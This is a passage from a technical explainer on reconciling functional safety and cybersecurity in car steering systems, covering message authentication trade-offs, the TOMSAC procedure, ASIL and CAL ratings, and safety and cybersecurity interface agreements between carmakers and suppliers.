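Carmakers first noticed the trade-off between safety and security on the CAN network. The usual defence against forged commands is a message authentication code, which the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. But a classic CAN message holds at most 8 bytes of data, and a common type of code is 16 bytes long. Sending the full code could take two extra messages for every command, and on a busy network they could delay braking and steering commands.

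Engineers therefore use lightweight versions. If a steering request has room for a 3-byte code, an attacker without the key has about a 1 in 17 million (2²⁴) chance of guessing it. At 100 attempts a second, a correct guess would take about 47 hours on average, and the motor would act on it only until the next genuine request arrived. With a 1-byte code, a guess would succeed about every 2.6 seconds. A short code may therefore be enough for a command that the car repeats many times a second, but it protects a one-off command, such as unlocking the doors, less well.

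Some attackers can work out a key by measuring how long cryptographic calculations take, and one defence is to add random delays. Menon and Vidalis note that this conflicts with safety analysis, which depends on a known worst-case running time. Code that always takes the same time would suit both safety and security teams, since its timing reveals nothing about the key and its worst case is easy to state.

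### Lockouts and shutdowns

The steering controller could stop the guessing by blocking a sender after several wrong codes. However, an attacker could then cut off genuine requests by sending wrong codes on purpose.

Lockouts can also endanger authorised users. *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* (Asplund, McDermid and colleagues, 2018) describes a lightly disguised case from a ship. The crew could put the engines into a mode that was more efficient for a while but made them less reliable in the long run. Access to the mode was unprotected, so the security engineers proposed a user name and password, with a lockout after repeated errors. The safety engineers realised that the crew might need the mode in a highly stressful situation, when a lockout could lead to deaths. They suggested instead a lock on the door of the room, which the crew could open in advance, while things were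 calmer. A door lock would not record who had changed the mode, but the security engineers accepted that risk.

Shutdowns are harder to reconcile with safety. An organisation under attack may turn off the affected system and restore a backup. Menon and Vidalis warn that this can prevent graceful degradation, the ability of a safety-critical system to lose functions gradually instead of failing all at once. If the steering controller shut down in a bend, the driver would lose steering assistance. The controller could instead use the same fallback as a replacement controller without the right key, ignoring outside requests but still assisting the driver. This works only while the attacker is outside the controller. Once an attacker has changed the controller's software, even the basic assistance can't be trusted, and the car needs a separate, simpler circuit to provide it.

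### The TOMSAC procedure

TOMSAC is meant to expose conflicts between safety and security requirements before anyone builds the system. It has the development, safety and security teams meet at three synchronisation points during the concept phase.

At the first synchronisation point, the teams agree on roles, responsibilities, schedules and the regulations they will follow.

The next meeting takes place at the end of the risk assessment, once the safety and cybersecurity goals exist. The teams draw a matrix with goals as rows and the system's assets as columns, and enter an O wherever a goal helps protect an asset. If a column has no O, the developers know the other two teams have missed something. Two more matrices compare safety goals with cybersecurity goals, one for each direction of influence. In these, an O means one goal helps achieve the other, and an X means they conflict. All three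 teams then agree on the goals, the risk levels and whether to reduce, avoid, share or retain each risk.

The teams turn the goals for risks they want to reduce into requirements and choose measures to meet them. At the third synchronisation point, they compare these measures in five steps:

1. The safety team marks how its own measures affect the safety requirements.
2. The security team does the same for its own measures and requirements.
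3. The security team shares its list of measures, and the safety team marks how they affect the safety requirements.
4. The safety team shares its list, and the security team marks how those measures affect the security requirements.
5. The two teams meet to discuss the results and agree on a final selection.

O again marks a measure that contributes to a requirement, and X marks one that may violate it. C marks a measure that the product must have to meet the requirement. If the teams have data on how effective a measure is, they can enter a number instead of an O. Finally, they agree with the developers on which part of the vehicle will carry out each measure.

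The third and fourth steps are the most valuable, because each team judges the other's measures against requirements it understands. The ship's security engineers did not foresee what a lockout would mean for a crew in danger. The process requires a lot of paperwork. The concept phase alone uses ten matrices, and product development adds four synchronisation points and 16 matrices.

### A matrix for the steering

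The illustrative matrix below combines the results of the first four steps for the power steering. The first two measures come from the safety team and the last two from the security team.

| Requirement | Cap the torque | Accept requests without a key after a repair | Authenticate requests | Shut down when attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: apply no unrequested torque | O | | C | O |
| Safety: keep assisting the driver | | | | X |
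| Safety: carry out genuine requests in time | | O | X | X |
| Security: keep forged requests from turning the wheels | O | X | C | O |

The C in the first row marks a conditional dependency, because a connected car can't rule out unrequested torque unless it authenticates requests. The torque cap is an example of reinforcement, because it helps both the safety and security teams.

The teams could remove most of the conflicts by replacing two measures, the shutdown and the exception for repaired controllers, with the assistance-only fallback. The fallback still gets an X for genuine requests, because the car loses its parking assistant for a time. That is a nuisance in an ordinary car, but could be dangerous in one that steers itself on motorways. Authentication also keeps its X until the developers show that the controller can check a code before the deadline.

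### Comparing alternatives

For conflicts that remain, TOMSAC uses tables from the Cyber Risk Assessment Framework (CRAF), the method that Asplund and colleagues used for the ship. One team writes down the risk it found, the measure it proposes and the data property affected. The other team adds any conflict it sees, and both record how they resolved it.

A list that links security properties of data to safety properties helps engineers find conflicts between the two. For example, it links authentication to integrity, which led the ship's engineers to ask whether the crew could still set the engine mode correctly. In another case, safety engineers wanted to use a wireless link instead of a cable that weakened a fuel tank. The list pointed to confidentiality, and the security engineers accepted the change because the link was encrypted. Asplund and colleagues based the list largely on expert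 judgement and say that it still needs validation.

A second table compares the alternatives. For the ship, it contained these ratings:

| Alternative | Security: probability | Security: impact | Safety: probability | Safety: impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | High | High | Low | Low |
| Require a password | Low | Low | High | High |
| Lock the room | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

The engineers chose the lock. They relied on judgment rather than a formula, and another team could have weighed a medium security risk differently. The table is useful mainly because it makes the safety and security teams look for a third option, and in this case the best one was outside the software.

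Asplund and colleagues estimate that early checks of this kind could save up to 20% of a project's cost. In one typical project, 16% of the requirements concerned security, and 5% of those had unexpected interactions with safety. Rework can cost up to 25 times as much as the original function, which gives 0.16 × 0.05 × 25 = 0.2. The estimate assumes that every such interaction would lead to the most expensive rework and that CRAF would catch them all.

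Sabaliauskaite and colleagues tried TOMSAC on a platoon, a group of vehicles that drive close together and follow speed instructions from the leader. Using a spreadsheet tool, they identified communication as a main source of conflict, since encryption delays messages that the vehicles need immediately. They propose more capable hardware, lighter encryption, or sending safety-critical data immediately and reserving thorough protection for less urgent data. That last idea is risky because an attacker would want to send false speed instructions. The platoon could instead authenticate these instructions without encrypting them, since their content is hardly secret. The trial illustrates how to apply TOMSAC, but without a comparison group it can't show whether the method finds more conflicts than an ordinary design review.

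### Conflicts among several requirements

A matrix that compares requirements in pairs can miss a conflict among three or more. *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2025) uses car brakes to study how requirements from a HARA and a TARA interact. It warns of security features that compromise safety and of sets of requirements that no design can satisfy together.

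To illustrate the second problem, suppose the brakes must respond within 100 milliseconds, the controller must authenticate every request, and the carmaker must keep its existing controller, which takes 150 milliseconds to authenticate a request. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three. The safety team might see no conflict between authentication and the deadline because it expects a faster controller, while the developers have already ordered the old one.

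Arnaboldi and colleagues use a simple logical model to classify interactions and consider whether a system still satisfies its requirements after it changes. Their classification extends the older idea of feature interaction, in which two functions work separately but interfere with each other in the same product. They suggest that knowing the types of interaction can help engineers revise a design even without formal methods. A TOMSAC team could apply this by rechecking its matrices after each design change. For example, adding a camera to a car's network may delay a braking message that used to arrive on time.

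### Who decides, and whether safety should always win

TOMSAC ends with a meeting but doesn't specify who decides if the teams still disagree. *Exploring the Interrelations Between Safety and Security* notes that managing both fields involves power relations between professionals, so without an agreed rule the more influential department may get its way. The teams could name a decision-maker at the first synchronisation point. This should probably be the person responsible for the whole vehicle, who can also approve options that neither team can pay for, such as a faster processor. Before giving way, a team should assess the risk that would remain, as the ship's security engineers did.

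Companies in the UK have less freedom to accept safety risks than security risks. Menon and Vidalis explain that UK law requires companies to reduce safety risks as far as is reasonably practicable, whereas the security risk they accept depends largely on their own appetite for risk.

Some engineers go further and argue that safety requirements should always come first. The case is strong when safety conflicts with privacy or money, since companies can compensate people for a stolen car but not for a death. But Asplund and colleagues object that a fixed rule can motivate attackers to endanger safety to get what they want. *Risk Assessments Considering Safety, Security* (2022) gives the example of someone who triggers an emergency procedure to open the exit doors and let intruders in. Similarly, if the steering accepted unauthenticated requests whenever authentication failed, an attacker could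 get requests accepted by making authentication fail.

A better rule is to put people's safety first, whichever team wrote the requirement. Authentication is a security measure, but it may prevent more deaths than the safety measure it conflicts with. The comparison should include what happens once attackers know which requirement takes priority.

The decision-maker can also make up for some of the safety or security given up. Menon and Vidalis recommend defence in depth, or overlapping layers of protection. On the ship, a camera in the locked room could have restored the record of who changed the engine mode. But extra layers have drawbacks. Menon and Vidalis point out that using diverse components, a standard safety technique, complicates the supply chain and gives attackers more places to interfere.

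### How unresolved conflicts appear later

If nobody settles a conflict during design, it may look like an ordinary fault at first. For example, steering requests might miss their deadline only when the network is busy, and testers could spend weeks looking for a loose connector before they suspect the authentication code.

Conflicts also arise when people work around a security measure. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues note that some drivers find fingerprint or face recognition cumbersome and might disable it, which leaves the car more vulnerable. A crew that fears being locked out might tape the password to the console.

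Safety and security teams should identify conflicts between their requirements before an attack. Menon and Vidalis note that security staff may let an attack continue to gather evidence or protect more valuable assets, while safety staff need to stop a dangerous situation as soon as possible. Security staff may also want to isolate a compromised unit that the rest of the system depends on to reach a safe state. If the teams have not agreed in advance which functions must keep running, they have to decide during the attack, while the cars are on the road.

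## Safety integrity levels and cybersecurity assurance levels compared

After settling the conflicts between the steering's requirements, a carmaker has to decide how rigorously to build and check each requirement. An automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) sets that rigor for safety requirements, and a cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) can set it for cybersecurity requirements. The steering gets the highest level on both scales, ASIL D and CAL 4, but the two levels come from different ratings and neither can replace the other.

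### How an ASIL is derived

An ASIL depends on the HARA's ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) describes the classes for each rating. S1 means light or moderate injuries, and S3 means life-threatening injuries that people may not survive. Exposure ranges from very low (E1) to high (E4). C1 means a driver can easily control the situation, and C3 means control is difficult or impossible.

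| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| | E3 | QM | A | B |
| | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| | E2 | QM | A | B |
| | E3 | A | B | C |
| | E4 | B | C | D |

QM stands for quality management and means the company's ordinary quality process is enough. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) reproduces the table from ISO 26262, in which the level depends on the sum of the three digits. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Self-steering at motorway speed scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10.

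If drivers could usually hold the wheel against the motor, controllability would be C2 and the steering would need only ASIL C. A weaker motor could justify that rating, but a torque cap in the software could not, because the HARA rates the system without its safety measures. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* rates failed brake lights ASIL B and the loss of both rear lights ASIL A. It also predicts that some systems will move to higher ASILs as cars become self-driving, since there may be no driver ready to take control.

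### What an ASIL demands

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that each safety requirement inherits the highest ASIL among the safety goals it serves. The level affects the design, the tests and how independent the people who check the work are.

ISO 26262 lists error-handling methods for software design and recommends some more strongly at higher levels. According to a table in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), it highly recommends graceful degradation from ASIL C upwards and independent parallel redundancy only at ASIL D. The steering team would therefore be expected to plan for a second, independent way of calculating or checking the torque.

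ISO 26262 recommends modified condition/decision coverage in testing, as EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* notes, and the strength of the recommendation depends on the ASIL. The tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the controller obeys a parking request only when the request is valid and the car is stationary, testers need one case in which both conditions hold, one in which only the request is invalid, and one in which only the car is moving. For ASIL B, C and D, engineers also have to calculate the probability of hardware failures.

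*Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) sets out how independent an assessment must be at each ASIL. ASIL A requires no independent assessment. At ASIL B, assessment by someone other than the person who did the work is recommended. ASIL C requires an assessor who reports to a different manager. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and the authority to release the product, so a manager trying to meet a delivery deadline can't also control the assessor's budget.

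### How a CAL is derived

The CAL appears in an informative annex of ISO/SAE 21434, so a company can comply with the standard without using it. Companies that use it assign a CAL to each cybersecurity goal. The annex's example bases the CAL on the impact of the threat scenario and the attack vector, meaning whether the attacker can work over a network, from an adjacent position, with local access, or only with physical access.

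The forged steering command has a severe impact and arrives over the internet, which is the worst combination, so it gets CAL 4. For attacks that need physical access, Breier and Hou report CAL 2 for the same severe impact and CAL 1 for a major or moderate one.

The CAL does not depend on attack feasibility. The steering attack had a risk value of 2 when the team assumed an attacker starting from scratch, and 5 when it assumed someone copying a published method, but the CAL is 4 in both cases. Lightman (2025) explains in *Overview of PAS 8475* that the level should rest on stable factors because risk can change over time. The team sets the CAL in the concept phase, and suppliers plan their tests and reviews around it. If the level changed whenever someone published an attack, a supplier might have to repeat months of work on a half-finished controller.

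Feasibility still matters indirectly, because the team writes cybersecurity goals only for risks it has decided to reduce. If it retains the steering's risk of 2, it has no goal to attach a CAL to.

The attack vector is not perfectly stable either. *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS* (Krzeszewski, 2024) describes plans to let companies consider other fixed factors, such as how many barriers separate a component from the internet. In its example, an immobiliser behind a secure gateway carries less risk than the radio that communicates with other vehicles and roadside equipment. That is reasonable as long as the gateway works, but the Jeep's gateway chip would have counted as a barrier until Miller and Valasek reprogrammed it.

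Physical attacks expose a larger weakness. Breier and Hou analyse a representative gateway unit with an open debug port. An attacker can buy one of these units second-hand and use the port to read a diagnostic key shared by every vehicle of that type. Breier and Hou give this attack a risk value of 4 out of 5, but the annex's example gives it CAL 1, even though the attacker needs physical access to only one unit. A company that relies on the CAL should check separately for secrets that many cars share.

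A higher CAL requires a wider range of activities or more thorough ones. For the steering controller, a team might supplement its ordinary tests with penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds software large numbers of malformed inputs. Each cybersecurity requirement takes the CAL of its goal, and each component must meet the highest CAL among its requirements. Under the plans Krzeszewski describes, the CAL affects the concept, development and validation phases but not the TARA or the work after release.

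### Cases in which the levels differ

The steering might suggest that ASIL D simply corresponds to CAL 4. Other cases, again with illustrative ratings, show that it doesn't:

| Case | ASIL | CAL |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested steering torque, command forged over the internet | D | 4 |
| The same torque, command forged with physical access | D | 2 |
| Fatal, uncontrollable malfunction in a very rare situation (E1), which an attacker can trigger over the internet | A | 4 |
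| Theft of location histories over the internet, rated severe for privacy | None | 4 |

No conversion table could produce all four rows, because each level depends on factors that don't affect the other. The ASIL reflects the driving situation and the driver's ability to recover, while the CAL reflects the attacker's position and harm other than injury.

### Splitting a level over two channels

ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers meet a requirement with two redundant elements and develop each to a lower level. Each element must be able to satisfy the requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Part 9 lists the permitted combinations. For example, ASIL D can become C(D) plus A(D), or B(D) twice, where the letter in brackets is the original level. For the steering, one controller could calculate the torque. A separate monitor with its own sensor and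 power supply could cut off the motor if the torque did not match the driver's effort. The carmaker could then develop both to ASIL B(D).

This works for random faults because they rarely coincide. If each channel failed dangerously once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. In practice, shared causes make joint failures more frequent, so ISO 26262 requires the channels to be independent.

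An attacker can cause two failures at once instead of waiting for them to coincide. If the controller and the monitor both trust the same network and the same key, one forged message can defeat both. Redundancy can even create a vulnerability. Rosenstatter and Olovsson, in *Open Problems when Mapping Automotive Security Levels to System Requirements*, warn of an attack on a pair of redundant modules in which each treats the other as the active one, while the attacker is actually sending the messages.

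Different barriers slow an attacker down, but the effort needed to break them at best adds up, whereas the probabilities of independent faults multiply. If each of two barriers takes a month to break, breaking both takes about two months, or little more than one if they share the same flaw. Two barriers developed to CAL 2 are therefore no substitute for one developed to CAL 4.

Many people wrongly assumed that running a program on two cores of a safety processor would also stop deliberately induced faults, although the ASIL D requirements do not mention security, according to InfoconDB's *Automotive microcontrollers. Safety != Security*.

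### Rigour and resistance

A CAL describes how carefully people worked, not how hard the product is to attack. A team could carry out every CAL 4 activity and still choose an authentication code that is too short. An ASIL is also largely a measure of rigour, but for random hardware faults engineers can check the result by calculating a failure probability, and a CAL has no equivalent check.

The joint ISO and SAE working group has proposed a separate measure for this, targeted attack feasibility (TAF). It is the highest attack feasibility allowed once the protective measures are in place. TAF 1 means medium feasibility, TAF 2 low and TAF 3 very low. If the steering team assumes an attacker who copies a published method, the risk value starts at 5. TAF 1 would reduce it to 4, TAF 2 to 3 and TAF 3 to 2. In Lightman's example, a customer sets a target of TAF 1 for a component's communication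 path, and the supplier chooses how to meet it. The customer doesn't have to reveal the architecture around the component.

However, TAF lacks the stability that the CAL was meant to provide. A controller that meets TAF 3 at launch may no longer meet it a year later because someone has published an easier attack. Such a target is useful only if the contract also specifies who must re-rate the attack and when.

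Breier and Hou propose that a team not count hardware as resistant to an attack until it has an evaluation of the specific protection in the configuration used. If a successful attack would have a major or severe impact, and would either affect other cars or defeat a check that other protections depend on, they want reviewable test results from hardware like that in production, rather than a description of the countermeasure. They cite a cipher whose designers had added a parity check to catch single flipped bits. The check failed because lasers typically flip several neighbouring bits at once.

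### The case for a common scale

Rosenstatter and Olovsson give practical reasons for aligning security levels with ISO 26262. Engineers in the industry already know and accept its processes, so a similar scheme would take less time to introduce. If each level also came with fixed requirements, carmakers could more easily tell suppliers what they want, and engineers would know how far to trust a component someone else built.

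*Towards a Standardized Mapping from Automotive Security Levels to Security Mechanisms* (2018) proposes five security levels, from 0 to 4, to match QM and ASIL A to D, and a table that assigns mandatory mechanisms to each. For messages, integrity at level 2 requires an authentication code with a key stored in advance, and authenticity at level 3 requires a fresh key for each session. A developer may leave out a mechanism if there is a good argument for it.

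Their own example shows why one number is not enough. They analysed a cruise control system and rated its braking function separately for six properties:

| Property | Level for braking |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3 |
| Integrity | 2 |
| Non-repudiation | 1 |
| Confidentiality | 1 |
| Availability | 3 |
| Authorisation | 3 |

With a single level of 3, the designers would have to encrypt braking messages, which are hardly secret, and the resulting delay could be dangerous. Separate ratings avoid this, but a safety engineer could not compare a list of six levels with a single ASIL.

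Rosenstatter and Olovsson also see problems with fixed requirements. Heavy vehicles that follow the SAE J1939 standard must send messages with exactly specified contents, which rules out encrypting them. Developers may know a better countermeasure than the prescribed one. Up to 25 years can pass between the design of a security function and the end of a vehicle's life, so today's list of mechanisms is likely to become outdated. But if the guidance is too loose, a carmaker has to evaluate every supplier's solution from scratch. The 2018 mapping illustrates how such a scheme would work, but the paper does not test whether the scheme makes cars harder to attack.

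A common scale makes most sense for independent review, because both fields have to decide how far removed the assessor should be from the people who did the work. Wooderson proposes using ISO 26262's degrees of independence for cybersecurity assessments too. On a three-level CAL scale, the lowest level would require no assessment, the middle level an assessor who reports to a different superior, and the highest an assessor from outside the department. A carmaker could then use one rule to appoint safety and cybersecurity assessors for the steering, while still deriving the ASIL and the CAL separately.

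### ISO/SAE PAS 8475

The three-level scale comes from the draft of ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a specification that will cover both CAL and TAF. The project started in November 2022 and has fallen behind schedule. In December 2024, Krzeszewski expected publication in October 2025. A year later, Wooderson expected it in the first quarter of 2026 (*Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, 2025). DIN, the German standards body, lists a draft dated July 2026 (*ISO/SAE DPAS 8475*, 2026), and in October 2026 Breier and Hou described the document as "under publication".

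The drafts reduced the CAL from four levels to three: basic, intermediate and advanced. The level determines which activities a team performs, how deeply and formally it performs them, and how independent the reviewers are. TAF appears only in an informative annex. Wooderson notes that the levels have been difficult to define in one way for everyone, because a method such as formal verification of hardware suits a chip designer but can't be applied to a whole vehicle.

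A publicly available specification is valid for three years, and the standards bodies can extend it once for another three. The working group intends to use the content of PAS 8475 in the second edition of ISO/SAE 21434, which Krzeszewski expected to take at least three years from 2026. In the meantime, both scales are in use. *Implementation of Automotive Cybersecurity Assurance Level* (2026), an SAE paper, still uses levels 1 to 4. A carmaker that writes "CAL 3" into a contract should therefore say which scale it means, because that is the second-highest level in the 2021 annex and the highest in the drafts of PAS 8475.

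## Dividing duties between carmakers and suppliers

Carmakers buy steering controllers and cellular units from suppliers, so an ASIL D or CAL 4 requirement often ends up in a supplier's contract. No single company knows the whole risk. The carmaker knows how fast the car goes, which units share a network and what the driver can do about a fault. The steering supplier knows how quickly the motor builds up torque and which messages the controller accepts. The maker of the cellular unit knows how someone might break into it. Knowledge about each unit is also divided among companies. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes chip vendors that build the hardware for storing keys, suppliers that integrate it into control units, and carmakers that set the vehicle's security policy.

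Attackers benefit from the division of duties between carmakers and suppliers, as the remote hack of a Chevrolet Impala showed. ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 therefore each require an interface agreement, a document that divides duties between customer and supplier. The requirement also applies further down the supply chain, for example between a steering supplier and its chip vendor.

### The safety agreement

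Under ISO 26262, a customer and its supplier set out their duties in a development interface agreement. ISO expects them to comply with the standard jointly and to agree on responsibilities for every phase from concept to decommissioning. The standard doesn't prescribe how to split the technical work, because projects differ too much.

Applied FuSa's *Development Interface Agreement* (2025), a podcast episode for safety engineers, advises companies to start the agreement while the supplier is preparing its offer and to finish it by the project kick-off. The standard lists eleven required contents. In summary, the two companies must:

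- name their safety managers
- agree on which safety activities they will adapt or leave out
- assign each activity and state who is responsible, who supports and who is only informed
- list the information and documents they will exchange
- record the targets for hardware failures
- choose the processes, methods and tools they will use together
- decide who validates safety, how someone will assess and report on the supplier's work, and how the customer's auditor can visit.

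Many companies divide duties using only a table that lists each document and the party responsible for it. According to Applied FuSa, such a table fully meets at most six of the eleven requirements. It usually omits the failure targets, for example. Suppose the carmaker allows the steering ten dangerous failures per billion hours, and the makers of the sensor and the controller each assume they can use all ten. Both could meet their targets while the steering as a whole has twenty.

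*DIA und die Schnittstelle zwischen OEM und Lieferant* (Gerstmayr, 2014) summarises who approved what under the standard's first edition. If the supplier did the hazard analysis, the customer had to verify it. The company responsible for the item wrote the safety concept, and both companies had to agree to it. The customer assessed the supplier's work at ASIL C and D. The second edition also lets the supplier arrange the assessment, internally or through an outside firm.

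The companies also need to agree on dates. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes projects at Ford in which the carmaker and each supplier had their own milestones. A steering supplier can't derive its safety requirements until it has the carmaker's safety goals. If the requirements are due before the goals arrive, its engineers have to guess. Frese and colleagues propose a map that shows which documents depend on which milestones. They report success in pilot projects on chassis electronics and driver assistance, but don't compare them with projects that didn't use the map.

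### The cybersecurity agreement

ISO/SAE 21434 calls its counterpart a cybersecurity interface agreement. Sii Poland's *The Cybersecurity Interface Agreement (CIA) and why you need one* (2026), a guide from an engineering services firm, recommends signing it before any project work starts, or at the latest before the threat analysis. Suppliers need to include penetration tests and outside assessments in their price, and negotiations often take months.

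The carmaker and supplier must record their responsibilities, how much information each will disclose, and what they will deliver at each milestone. Sii Poland also recommends setting deadlines for disclosing vulnerabilities and delivering fixes, and naming contacts for incidents, who are often not the people who run the project.

The German carmakers' association (VDA) offers a template for dividing these duties in its *Recommendation for Cyber Security Interface Agreement (CSIA), with reference to ISO/SAE 21434* (2021). The carmaker is responsible for the threat analysis, and the supplier checks it against a generic analysis of its own part. The supplier is responsible for the part's specification and tests, and for an incident response plan. The carmaker then validates the cybersecurity goals. The template recommends sharing the specification in full so that both companies can approve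 it. For most other documents, the carmaker receives a summary and can read the full version only on site.

Sii Poland advises a separate agreement for each pair of companies, but Applied FuSa sees advantages in a safety agreement that also divides work among the suppliers. Separate contracts are clearer, but they leave the steering supplier and the cellular supplier with no duties to each other, even though a forged steering command passes through both their products. A carmaker could keep the contracts separate and attach to each the same technical sheet, which would list which unit filters messages and which authenticates them.

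### An example for the steering

The illustrative table below combines the safety and cybersecurity agreements that a carmaker might sign with the two suppliers. The responsible company does the work, the approving company signs it off, and an informed company only receives the result.

| Task | Carmaker | Steering supplier | Cellular supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Responsible | Supports with data on the motor's torque and response time | Informed that its unit offers a route to an ASIL D function |
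| Threat analysis | Responsible for the whole attack path | Supports by rating attacks on the controller | Supports by rating break-ins over the internet |
| Vulnerability reports | Approves the risk rating and informs the other supplier within two working days | Responsible for flaws in the controller | Responsible for flaws in the cellular unit, including its open-source software |
| Evidence | Approves the suppliers' evidence and is responsible for testing the whole car | Responsible for the controller's safety and security test reports | Responsible for penetration test reports and a list of software components |
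| Support after production ends | Approves any change to the end date and informs owners | Responsible for fixes for 15 years | Responsible for fixes for 15 years |

The carmaker has to pass on vulnerability reports because a flaw in one supplier's product can invalidate another's analysis. If someone publishes an easy way to break into the cellular unit, the forged steering command becomes more feasible even though the controller hasn't changed. The carmaker also has to test the whole car, since each supplier tests only its own unit.

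### Parts developed before the customer is known

Semiconductor Engineering notes that chip designers often don't fully know the final application when they deliver a design. A supplier may also develop one cellular unit for several carmakers. ISO 26262 calls a part developed this way a "safety element out of context". Its maker assumes a use, derives requirements from that use and states the assumptions. ISO exempts off-the-shelf parts of this kind from the rules on interface agreements, but the assumptions must still be validated in the actual application.

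In an example from VDA's 2025 volume on technical risk analysis, a carmaker installs a sensor that works reliably up to 85°C in a place that can reach 100°C. The carmaker has to treat the difference as a new or modified risk. It can then require the supplier to specify the sensor for 100°C, which may mean changing the contract.

Assumptions about security are harder to check. The maker of a cellular unit might assume that "a gateway protects the driving network", but the Jeep Cherokee had a gateway and was still hacked. A more useful assumption would be that the gateway blocks all steering messages from the cellular unit and accepts only signed software, because the carmaker can test both conditions.

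### Checking suppliers

UN Regulation 155, which carmakers must meet to get a vehicle type approved, requires them to manage cybersecurity risks in their supply chains. According to *Securing Smart Vehicles* (Mohamed, Aslan and Arafa, 2025), carmakers widely require their direct suppliers to comply with Automotive SPICE for Cybersecurity.

Automotive SPICE is a model for rating a company's development processes. Assessors interview staff, read documents and compare what they find with a list of expected practices. The supplement, VDA's *Automotive SPICE® for Cybersecurity* (2024), covers six processes: selecting suppliers, managing risks, writing requirements, implementing them, verifying the implementation and validating the result. For the steering controller, an assessor would check that the supplier can trace each cybersecurity requirement to a goal and each goal to a threat scenario.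 Carmakers can use summaries of past assessments to shortlist bidders, and can ask a bidder to correct weaknesses as part of the contract.

A good rating doesn't show that the product is secure, because the assessment includes no in-depth technical analysis. The assessment also leaves some company-wide duties under ISO/SAE 21434 to a separate audit.

Suppliers may also overlook work that the model doesn't mention. Mohamed and colleagues studied four projects at one organisation that used the model's first edition. In one, engineers who worked from the model didn't know that ISO/SAE 21434 requires an item definition. The 2024 edition added the item, its functions and its boundaries to the risk management process.

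Frese and colleagues recommend that carmakers focus their safety assessments on engineering documents instead of process descriptions. The assessors compare each safety requirement from the carmaker with the supplier's version, then spot-check the more detailed requirements. They would notice, for example, if the supplier had turned "no unrequested torque" into "no torque above the cap".

VDA's 2025 volume describes how a customer can check and use a supplier's risk analysis in four phases:

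1. The customer specifies the scope, format and method, asks for a list of assumptions about the part's use, and checks that the delivered analysis is complete and consistent.
2. Its engineers compare the analysis with the conditions in the actual car.
3. They add the valid risks to their own analysis, assess any new ones and send new requirements back to the supplier.
4. They verify and validate the combined analysis and the resulting measures.

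The second phase should go into more detail when a part has a high ASIL or uses new technology. The level of detail also depends on how mature the supplier's processes are, and an Automotive SPICE assessment is one source of evidence for this. For example, a carmaker could examine a steering supplier's analysis more closely if the supplier's processes had received a poor rating.

The volume also shows why a carmaker can't just collect its suppliers' analyses. A supplier may analyse what happens if its own unit fails to send data, but the customer has to work out what happens when other companies' units send faulty data. The forged steering command is a problem of this kind.

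### How the division of duties fails

None of the eleven items required in the safety agreement links it to the cybersecurity agreement. Suppose the cellular supplier adds a function that lets owners park their cars by phone. Its cybersecurity agreement requires a new threat analysis, but the steering supplier's safety agreement doesn't mention threat analyses, so the steering supplier may never learn that parking requests can now come from outside the car.

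VDA's 2025 volume recommends coordinating the results of the threat analysis with the hazard analysis and adding any missing hazards. Companies could make this binding by listing both analyses in both agreements and requiring a review of both whenever either analysis changes. LHP's *The Development Interface Agreement playbook* lists a missing or broken update mechanism among the four most common failures auditors find in safety agreements.

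Withheld analyses are harder to deal with, because suppliers have good reasons for secrecy. A risk analysis can reveal trade secrets, and a threat analysis could help an attacker. A summary is a reasonable compromise, but only if it includes the assumptions. A summary that gives the forged steering command a risk value of 2 is misleading if it leaves out the supplier's assumption that the attacker starts from scratch.

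Carmakers withhold information too. Sii Poland notes that a carmaker may do the threat analysis itself and share only the resulting requirements. A steering supplier told only to "authenticate requests" may not realise that the controller must also reject a genuine request that an attacker has recorded and replayed. Each company should disclose at least its assumptions and every attack step that crosses into another company's product, but details of a unit's internal design can stay on site.

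The longest-lasting gap arises when no company is obliged to fix a flaw. For example, a researcher might find one in the cellular unit 12 years after the car's launch, when the supplier no longer maintains the software and the carmaker has never had the source code. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026) maps one carmaker's obligations under EU law, UN regulations and ISO/SAE 21434 when information about a vulnerability passes between companies. The map has 38 rows and includes 19 links that exist only by contract, so regulation doesn't require them if the carmaker leaves them out of its agreements.

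A carmaker can't count on the EU's vulnerability database to list unfixed flaws in a supplier's parts, because the EU's cybersecurity agency doesn't add a flaw reported to it until a fix exists and the maker agrees.

Free software widens the gap. Automotive SPICE for Cybersecurity requires no interface agreement for software that comes without support. This is realistic, since there may be nobody to sign one, but someone still has to watch for flaws and install the fixes. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) found known vulnerabilities that vehicle makers had not fixed, although patches had existed since as early as 2017, and attributes this to companies using outdated components to save money.

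VDA's template makes customer and supplier jointly responsible for analysing and managing vulnerabilities. That works while both have engineers on the project, but years later each may expect the other to act. A carmaker that uses the template should name one owner for each component, including free software, and require the owner to provide fixes until a set date. It should also secure the right to the source code and build tools in case the owner goes out of business.

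## Maintaining safety and security after release

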